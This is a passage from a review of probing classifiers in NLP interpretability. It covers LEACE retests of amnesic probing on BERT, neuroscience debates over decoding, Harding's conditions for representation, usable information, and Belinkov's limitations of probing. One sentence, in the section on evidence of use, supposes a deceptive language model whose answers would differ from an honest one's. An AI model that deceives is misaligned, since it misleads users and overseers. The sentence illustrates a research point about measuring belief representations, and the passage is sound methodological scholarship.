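So the evidence still supports the claim that BERT's word predictions depend on these three properties, but the effects are much smaller than Elazar and colleagues reported. The drop for dependency labels was 87 points in the original experiment, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. For coarse parts of speech it was 32, 7 and 4. Most of the original drop must have come from the loss of other information. These results come from single runs, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say that repeated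 runs were similar.

The finding that accuracy falls most for grammatical words still partly holds. LEACE lowered accuracy by 68 points for determiners and 60 for conjunctions, but didn't lower it for nouns or verbs. Particles, such as the "to" in "to go", were among the worst affected words in the original experiment with masked words, but neither new method affected them. Some of these categories seem to contain very few words, since every figure for conjunctions is a multiple of 20%.

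Dobrzeniecka and colleagues couldn't retest named entities or phrase boundaries because they couldn't obtain the data. They argue that little was lost, since INLP had given no clear results for these properties. This doesn't fit the named entity results, where targeted removal had caused a drop of 11 points and random removal a drop of 1.4.

Their argument is more reasonable for phrase boundaries, where INLP removed few directions. Its random control was therefore fair, and a gentler method is unlikely to reveal a large drop that INLP missed. Still, the best-known example of a property that BERT encodes but doesn't use rests on one removal method, applied to the last layer of one model.

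## Must information be used before a network can be said to represent it?

Suppose the result for phrase boundaries holds up, and BERT's last layer carries information about boundaries that the model doesn't use to predict words. Researchers could still disagree over whether the layer represents phrase boundaries. Neuroscientists and philosophers have had the same argument about brains. The argument is partly about what "represent" means, but it also affects which experiment a researcher should run.

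### Decoding brain activity

Neuroscientists train classifiers on recordings of brain activity much as language researchers train probes on vectors. In a simple experiment, a person in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, views stripes in one of two orientations at a time. The signals from many small blocks of brain tissue form a vector, and a linear classifier learns to predict the orientation from that vector.

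In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) reject a common inference they call the decoder's dictum, which holds that if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. They find this assumption in individual studies and reviews. *Canonical template tracking*, a paper on fMRI methods, makes the same assumption when it states that above-chance decoding reveals the content of brain representations.

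A serious argument for the dictum is that the brain has to read its own signals, and on many accounts a neuron can do so by adding up weighted inputs, roughly as a linear classifier does. If a linear classifier can extract the orientation of the stripes, a neuron further along could too, so the information is in a format the brain can use.

Ritchie and colleagues reply that a classifier can resemble the way the brain reads signals and still rely on different information. A linear classifier will use almost any difference between two conditions. For example, researchers understand fairly well how cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) encode orientation, but they disagree about what classifiers pick up there. The classifiers could be picking up uneven sampling of the orientation-sensitive cells, a large-scale bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or a response to the edges of the stimulus.

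Decoding accuracy can also mislead researchers about which region represents a feature more strongly. In one study they cite, classifiers decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5/MT+, although most cells in V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Failure to decode is equally unreliable as evidence that a region lacks the information. Classifiers using fMRI data could not identify individual faces from certain areas of the macaque brain, but recordings from single neurons showed that those areas strongly represent facial identity.

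A defender of the dictum might ask for evidence linking the decoded information to behaviour. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, people judged the category of a shape. Classifiers could decode the category from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, but from the latter only on trials that the person got right. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as better evidence but not as sufficient, because a region can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses. They prefer experiments in which a psychological model predicts behaviour from the arrangement of the activity patterns. For example, people reacted faster to stimuli whose patterns lay further from the classifier's boundary.

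The two sides seem to mostly agree on what representation is. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019) defines a pattern as representing information if its function is to convey that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues assume something similar, but they object that decoding is poor evidence of representation in this sense.

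The objection applies only partly to language models. A probe receives exactly the same activations as the next layer, so it avoids the problems of a blurred scan. But it can still exploit correlated information, such as whether other nouns in the sentence are singular or plural when the target is whether the subject is singular or plural. Researchers can also edit a network's activations precisely, which is a more direct test than measuring reaction times.

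### Choosing a probe for a purpose

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, applied lessons from neuroscience to probing. One lesson, about "decoding from the retina", is that a powerful enough classifier could in principle identify objects from activity in the retina, but this wouldn't mean that the retina recognises objects. The same problem arises when probing the lower layers of a network.

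They recommend choosing a probe to suit the research goal. The researcher has to choose both the probe's complexity and its direction. A decoder predicts the property from the activations, as in most probing experiments, while an encoder predicts the activations from the property. The table applies their five goals to the grammatical number of a sentence's subject.

| Goal | Example question | Suitable probe |
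|---|---|---|
| Test predictability | Can any function recover number from the vector? | A decoder of any complexity |
| Compare sets of features | Does number or tense explain more of the variation in the vectors? | Usually an encoder |
| Guide an intervention | Which part of the vector should the experimenter change? | Either kind, of any complexity |
| Test usability | Could the next layer easily extract number? | A decoder that resembles the next layer |
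| Find structure | Does a flat boundary separate singular from plural? | Either kind, preferably simple |

When the goal is to guide an intervention, the probe is used only to find what to change. When the goal is to assess usability, Ivanova and colleagues share the concern that a linear probe may be a poor model of a non-linear layer.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned ideas from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests for language models. Harding proposes that activations represent a property if they meet three conditions:

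- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

The third condition exists because representations should help explain a network's errors as well as its successes. In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that this happened because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an activation can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

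The test for information is an ordinary probe with a low loss on new examples. The test for use is harder, because nobody knows how the network's later layers read the property. Harding's solution is to take accurate probes that could plausibly resemble those layers and use them as stand-ins. An intervention $a$ reduces the information about a property $z$ in a vector $\mathbf{h}$ if every such probe $g_z$ becomes less certain:

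$$H\bigl(g_z(a(\mathbf{h}))\bigr) > H\bigl(g_z(\mathbf{h})\bigr),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty in the probe's prediction. The intervention should also leave other properties alone, so for any other property $y$, the predictions of its probes should hardly change:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(g_y(\mathbf{h})\,\|\,g_y(a(\mathbf{h}))\bigr) \approx 0.$$

If the network's output then gets worse in the way one would expect from losing $z$, the network was using $z$. To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter instead moves the stand-in probes' predictions towards the correct label, again leaving other properties alone, and checks whether the output improves.

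No experiment can train every plausible probe or check every other property. Harding therefore presents these definitions as an ideal that experiments approximate to different degrees.

### Testing grammatical number

Harding uses a sentence in which BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children … at us". The correct verb is "waves", because "man" is singular. The three tests would go roughly like this:

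1. Train probes to predict the subject's number, and check them on new sentences.
2. Make the number of "man" uncertain without disturbing the number of "children" or the structure of the sentence. If BERT uses the subject's number, it should now give "waves" and "wave" similar probabilities.
3. Find a sentence in which BERT prefers the wrong verb form, correct the subject's number in the vector, and see whether BERT switches to the right form.

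The second test shows why the output must change in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. A shift to 50% each would be evidence that the model uses grammatical number, but a shift to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were" would not be, even if it made the answer wrong, because the singular verb would still be far more probable than the plural.

Existing experiments cover parts of this procedure. AlterRep, which moves vectors to the opposite grammatical number, made BERT choose the wrong verb form, but it also changed some other information. Giulianelli and colleagues corrected some agreement errors, but in a different network, an LSTM.

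The condition requires only that misrepresentation be possible, but the third test needs an actual error to correct, so it cannot be applied to a model that always gets number right. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) suggest a way around this in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They consider the condition redundant for representations of truth, because a test of use already involves switching true to false. The same seems to hold for number, since switching the representation of a singular subject to plural deliberately creates a misrepresentation.

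Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the condition for a different reason, arguing that misrepresentation does not by itself explain failure. A map of Toronto that is accurate only about the highways still works well for a driver who stays on them. This example is consistent with Harding's claim, which is only that misrepresentation typically makes the output worse.

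Yetman objects to tying representation to a single task. A map helps to explain how its owner gets from any part of the city to any other, and a representation should likewise explain behaviour across many tasks. If so, the experimenter should check whether changing the subject's number affects later pronouns, such as "he" and "they", as well as verbs.

Neither Harding nor Yetman claims that a network must use information to represent it. Harding calls the three conditions building blocks for a theory and says they should not be taken as necessary and sufficient. Yetman offers four conditions that are jointly sufficient but takes no position on whether they are necessary. A researcher could therefore accept their tests as good evidence of representation while leaving open whether a network can represent a property it doesn't use.

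### The case for unused information

Information can also matter because someone could use it later. Few people use BERT to fill in blanks; most attach a new output layer and train it on another task. If that layer is linear and the rest of the network stays frozen, the layer is a linear probe, and its accuracy directly measures performance on the new task, whether or not BERT used the information during pre-training. Ravichander and colleagues warn about probing, but they allow that information a network doesn't need for its original task can be valuable for this reason.

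Ritchie and colleagues mention a similar case in neuroscience. Brain–machine interfaces decode neural activity to move a cursor or a prosthetic limb, and their engineers pay little attention to whether the brain decodes these signals the same way.

Yetman distinguishes information that a system can exploit from information that it does exploit. A map can guide a journey before its owner goes anywhere, and Yetman counts it as exploitable if the owner can navigate by it, but not if they can only use it to soak up spilled milk. By analogy, a layer might hold grammatical number in a form that later layers could use, even if they don't need it for the current sentence.

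Some philosophical theories tie representation closely to carrying information. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), write that if mental representation requires only carrying information, language models face no special barrier to representing the world. But almost everything carries information about something else. Yetman's map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody would call it a map of the ink supply. And if BERT never produces the same vectors for different inputs, its vectors carry information about every property of the sentence. The argument for availability therefore needs a stricter standard than mutual information.

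### Usable information

Xu and colleagues supplied one in 2020. Their usable information measures how much a given family of functions, $\mathcal{V}$, can learn about a property from a representation:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\mathbf{h}\to\mathbf{z}) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(\mathbf{z}) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{h}).$$

The first term is the lowest expected loss that any function in the family can reach without the representation as input, and the second is the lowest with it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information. Hewitt and colleagues based their conditional probes on this measure, with the chosen type of probe as the family.

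In an invented example, a representation consists of two numbers, each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. The subject is plural when the numbers differ and singular when they match. The mutual information between the representation and the label is 1 bit, because the two numbers always determine whether the subject is singular or plural. For linear probes, the usable information is 0 bits, because the average vector is the same for singular and plural subjects. A perceptron with one hidden layer can extract the full bit.

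Now suppose the next layer compares the two numbers and stores the result as a single number. The usable information for linear probes rises from 0 bits to 1, although no layer can add mutual information. The rise reflects that the layer has made grammatical number easier to extract. Similarly, De Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) write of brains in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* that the amount of information potentially available depends on the decoding method.

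A network may not use the usable information in its representations. Usable information is measured with the best function in a family, whereas a trained network's next layer has one fixed set of weights, which may ignore grammatical number completely. The best function is the right one to consider when planning to train a new output layer, but when explaining the network's present behaviour, it shows only what a layer of that type could have done.

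### Which disagreements would change an experiment?

Two researchers might agree that a linear probe can recover grammatical number from a layer, and that removing number without disturbing other information has no effect on the output. One says that the layer represents number, and the other says that it only carries information about number. If they expect the same result from every further experiment, they disagree only about how to use the word "represent".

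This kind of dispute arises easily because machine-learning researchers call any internal vector a representation, while Harding and Yetman use the word much more narrowly. Favela and Machery (2024), in *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation in the Neural and Psychological Sciences"*, discuss the option of leaving the concept imprecise, as biologists have done with "gene", since a loose term can be useful across disciplines. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, also defend the term, and see its ambiguity as a sign of science in progress. In a probing paper, though, "represents number" could refer to a probe's score or to an effect on the output, so "decodable" and "used" are clearer terms.

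Other disagreements lead to different predictions. Someone who thinks that linear decodability is good evidence of use will expect removing a linearly decodable property to damage the output more often than a sceptic will. Ivanova and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had shown systematically that simpler probes are more likely to find features with a causal role. Researchers could test this by removing properties that are equally decodable, some by linear probes and others only by non-linear ones, and comparing the effects.

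Researchers who disagree about which functions should count as readers will choose different probes, and in the invented example they will also disagree about whether the first layer makes number available at all. Researchers who disagree about whether representation is relative to a task will test different ranges of outputs. A researcher interested only in reuse can skip the intervention, train a new output layer and measure how well it performs.

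Evidence of use is also much harder to obtain for some properties than for others. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that if an experimenter changes "People" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is". An experimenter can't predict how changing a belief should affect the output without knowing the model's goal, because accurate beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would give different answers.

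## What did the reviews agree on, and did later studies follow their advice?

The main reviews agreed that a high probing score doesn't show that a network uses a property. In a 2021 article, Belinkov discussed this problem along with four others and recommended controls for them. Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers took his advice.

### From a caveat to a main objection

In a short passage on limitations, Belinkov and Glass complained mildly that most analysis work measured correlation and that "what may be lacking is a measure of causation". Earlier in the survey, they had described without objection the common practice of using a probe's score to judge the quality of the representations and, by proxy, of the original model.

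They thought the negative correlation between translation quality and probe scores might mean that good translation systems don't learn certain aspects of sentence meaning. But they also cited Artetxe and colleagues, who uncovered hidden information in word embeddings by applying a linear transformation. A better translation system might instead score lower on a probe because it stores the same information in a less accessible form.

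They cited one experiment that measured causation, in which Giulianelli and colleagues corrected an LSTM's agreement errors. They objected that the team had not reported how the correction affected the model's overall quality, such as its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. If the correction had damaged the model's other predictions, the experiment would be weaker evidence that the correction acted on grammatical number. Belinkov later described the effect on general language modelling as small.

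Tenney and colleagues wrote more bluntly in 2019 that observing a pattern "does not tell us how it is used", and Rogers and colleagues quoted them in 2020. By then, experiments had begun to support the warning, first with control datasets and then with amnesic probing.

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov called the disconnect between the probe and the original model "a main limitation" of the method. The network produces the vectors, but its own predictions don't affect the probe's score. Belinkov wrote that early work had largely assumed that the network uses what the probe finds.

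Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the same objection to interpretability research in general. They use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates claims about association, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't support the next kind.

Joshi and colleagues give the example of a language model that refuses some requests. If a layer's activations predict refusals, refusal is decodable from that layer. But an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. They therefore don't accept a probe's success as evidence that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there.

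In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared probing results with model behaviour, using several kinds of probe on models of several types and sizes. They concluded that probing for syntax fails to explain how well models perform on targeted syntax tests. Like earlier comparisons of this kind, this one can't show which properties a particular model uses.

### Belinkov's five limitations

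Belinkov released his article as a preprint in 2021, and *Computational Linguistics* published it in 2022. The first of the five limitations of probing it lists is the lack of proper comparisons. He recommends comparing probes with baselines, controls and an upper bound, which could be human performance, the best published result, or the score of a model trained to predict the property directly from the text. A probe accuracy of 87.8% is close to the limit if such a model reaches 88%, but well below it if the model reaches 99%.

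The second limitation is the choice of probe. A few studies found that simple and complex probes rank networks in the same order, but Belinkov points out that the order can change if researchers compare selectivity instead of accuracy.

He also describes ways to avoid training a new classifier. For example, researchers can score every pair of words in a sentence using attention weights or distances between vectors, then turn those scores into a parse tree with a standard algorithm. This method has no weights to fit to the labels, so it can't memorise them, but the parsing algorithm adds some structure of its own. Cao, Sanh and Rush tried an approach between training a new classifier and training nothing. They learned which of the network's own weights to switch off so that the rest would predict the property, and got a better balance of accuracy and complexity than with a non-linear probe.

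The third limitation is correlation, and the fourth is that researchers draw conclusions about tasks and models from particular datasets. Two published networks often differ in their training text as well as their architecture, so a difference in their probe scores may not be due to architecture. Belinkov would prefer to compare different architectures trained on the same data, or one architecture trained on different datasets. He cites one study that varied the training data, by Zhang and colleagues in 2021, which found that models need less data to encode syntactic and semantic properties than to encode commonsense knowledge. He adds that researchers had paid little attention to the size and composition of the probing dataset.

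The fifth is that researchers must choose a property before they start. This usually limits them to properties that somebody has already annotated, often only in English. They also tend to choose properties they expect to matter for the original task, which can bias their conclusions. Michael, Botha and Tenney tried to loosen this restriction in 2020 with a probe that sorts examples into its own clusters while it learns to predict a property. Some clusters matched known categories, such as phrases that refer to people, but others matched nothing that common datasets label. Belinkov calls this an isolated effort.

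### Matching the evidence to the claim

Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to make. Relative claims are more feasible, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. Relative claims still need care, because the ranking of two networks can reverse when the probe is trained on more data.

The table pairs the evidence he recommends with the mistakes it can help to prevent.

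| Claim | Evidence needed | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The representation carries information about the property | A score above a majority or untrained baseline, with an upper bound for comparison | Reporting accuracy alone |
| The property is easier to extract from one representation than another | The same probe and data for both, and a measure of complexity such as description length | Treating a small gap in accuracy as a difference in quality |
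| The score doesn't come from memorised words | A low score on a control task | Assuming that the probe only reads out information |
| The original task led the network to encode the property | A lower score after training on a control dataset | Assuming that the task required whatever a probe can decode |
| A new type of probe is better | Accuracy at several levels of complexity | Reporting only the most accurate version |
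| One architecture encodes the property better | Both architectures trained on the same data | Comparing published models trained on different text |
| The network uses the property | An intervention that changes the output in the expected way | Inferring use from the probe's score |

He doesn't expect every study to include all of these checks.

His advice on controls is incomplete for researchers who probe sentences. He recommends control tasks for properties of words and control datasets for properties of sentences, as if the two served the same purpose. But a control dataset alone doesn't show how much the probe learned by itself. An untrained baseline or a control task adapted to sentences would help measure this.

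### Has probing improved any systems?

Belinkov had hoped that probing would suggest ways to improve the models under study, but he found few successful examples.

In 2020, Qingqing Cao and colleagues sped up question answering by drawing on evidence that the lower layers of language models deal with local patterns and the higher layers with more global ones. They changed a model so that its lower layers processed the question and the passage separately, and only its higher layers processed them together. The lower layers could then process a passage once, and the model could reuse the result for many questions. Dalvi and colleagues used an analysis of redundancy in language models to design a more efficient way of adapting them to new tasks.

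Krishna, Toshniwal and Livescu trained intermediate layers of speech recognition models on phonetic labels as well, partly because of a study of which layers hold phonetic information. Belinkov also mentions a discussion of how probing could help people choose a translation model for a particular language.

The evidence for crediting probing itself is modest, because the first two cases also relied on other methods of analysis and the last is only a suggestion. Still, engineers can use a probing result without first proving that the network uses the property, because they can test the modified system directly.

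### What remained in dispute

The reviews did not settle which probe to use. Belinkov says the choice depends on the researcher's goal, but that does not resolve how to measure ease of extraction.

The reviews also didn't settle how to interpret interventions. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can identify features that a model uses, and Elazar and colleagues concluded that probes don't always do so. Belinkov presents these conclusions as contrary, but I think they are compatible. The two teams also studied different networks and properties.

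A more serious problem is that the interventions may be unreliable. Belinkov wrote before the main critique of removal methods and before gentler ones such as LEACE. Even interventions that don't try to erase a property may not generalise. Agarwal and colleagues report that Tucker, Qian and Levy could predictably change a model's behaviour by editing its representations, but that the effects were not robust across models or probes.

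Researchers also disagreed about what a negative result shows. Belinkov quotes Hupkes and colleagues, who wrote that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Tenney and colleagues had warned that a probe can miss a pattern that is present. None of Belinkov's five limitations deals specifically with low scores, although a weak probe or too few labelled examples could easily cause them. An intervention that has no effect is also ambiguous, since later layers may rebuild what the experimenter removed.

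Negative results are uncommon. *The Grammar of Transformers* reports that 85% of 147 studies that used probing recovered syntactic information, while the rest had mixed results or failed. The review warns that this share may partly reflect a preference for publishing positive findings. Success rates were also similar across different kinds of syntax, although models' behaviour varied clearly between them, so probing isn't much help in identifying which kinds a model handles poorly.

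### Did practice change?

The two largest reviews of probing research don't report how many studies used a control task or an untrained baseline. For *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) filtered about 28,000 papers from 2015 to August 2023 by how often each used the words "probe" and "probing". They checked the 493 matches by hand, added some important studies the filter had missed, and ended up with 274 papers.

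Of these, 51.8% tested for particular linguistic phenomena and 35.7% used probing to analyse something else, such as the effect of fine-tuning. Only 12.5%, or about 34 studies, were mainly about the method itself. That figure doesn't measure how widely researchers adopted the controls, because a study of verb tense could include a control task and still belong to the first group.

Waldis and colleagues found that 74% of the studies trained a classifier, and 20% had the model fill in blanks. A few percent relied on attention patterns or other methods. Belinkov had recommended using methods without learned weights where possible, but many of these studies came out before his article, so the figures aren't a good test of its influence.

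They also found that the studies about method covered only 24 language models and 36 probing tasks, compared with 161 models and 289 tasks across all the studies. So researchers had tested the proposed improvements on a fairly narrow range of models and tasks.

The *Holmes* benchmark that Waldis and colleagues built after their review follows much of the advice. They trained linear probes on 208 datasets for 59 language models and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They also measured description length, and they ran control tasks on the smaller models only, to save computation. The average selectivity was 0.31 on a scale where a perfect score on the real task is 1.

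They found that datasets with higher probe scores also tended to have higher selectivity (rank correlation 0.65), and took this as strong evidence that the scores are reliable. But selectivity is calculated from the probe's score, so some correlation is built in. The 0.64 correlation between scores and compression, which they calculate from description length, has a similar problem because both depend on how well a probe predicts the same labels.

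The benchmark mainly ranks models against each other, as Belinkov would advise, but some of its conclusions are stronger than the probes can support. BERT-like encoders beat other models in 52% of comparisons, while GPT-like decoders did so in 21%. Waldis and colleagues attribute this gap to the fact that decoders cannot use the words that come later. That is plausible, but the models were also trained on different text, which could also explain the gap. Waldis and colleagues also treat a probe's score as an approximation of a model's "understanding".

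A comparison by Waldis and colleagues shows why that is risky. They ranked models on BLiMP, a collection of paired acceptable and unacceptable sentences, once with probes and once by prompting the models. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.05. They blame the prompting method, since most of its scores were below chance. They may be right, but without an intervention or a better behavioural test, there is no evidence that the probes' ranking reflects the information the models use.

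*The Grammar of Transformers* reviews 337 studies of syntax published up to July 2025, of which only 19% used interventional methods. This figure includes studies that did no probing, so it doesn't measure how often researchers follow a probe with an intervention. The review's public database has 32 variables for each study, but the published descriptions of these variables don't mention controls or baselines.

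The review also found that the number of probing studies on BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. It suggests that one reason may be growing awareness of the method's limitations, including Belinkov's criticism. Other likely explanations are the overall decline in syntax research after 2022 and researchers' move from BERT-like models to GPT-like ones. Some probing may also have been counted in another category, because the review classifies a study as mechanistic if it investigates a model's internal workings, even if it includes a probe.

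Audits of causal claims are no more informative about probing. *Position* (2026) examined ten papers on mechanistic interpretability, but only two were about probing. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often describe associations in causal language, but their main examples involve other methods.

The counts are more useful for the fifth limitation, the dependence on existing annotations. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, 69% of the studies tested only English, and 58% of the results came from BERT and its variants. Probing was most dominant in research on parts of speech and parse trees. The review links the focus on parts of speech partly to how easy it is to find labelled text and to treat tagging as classification.
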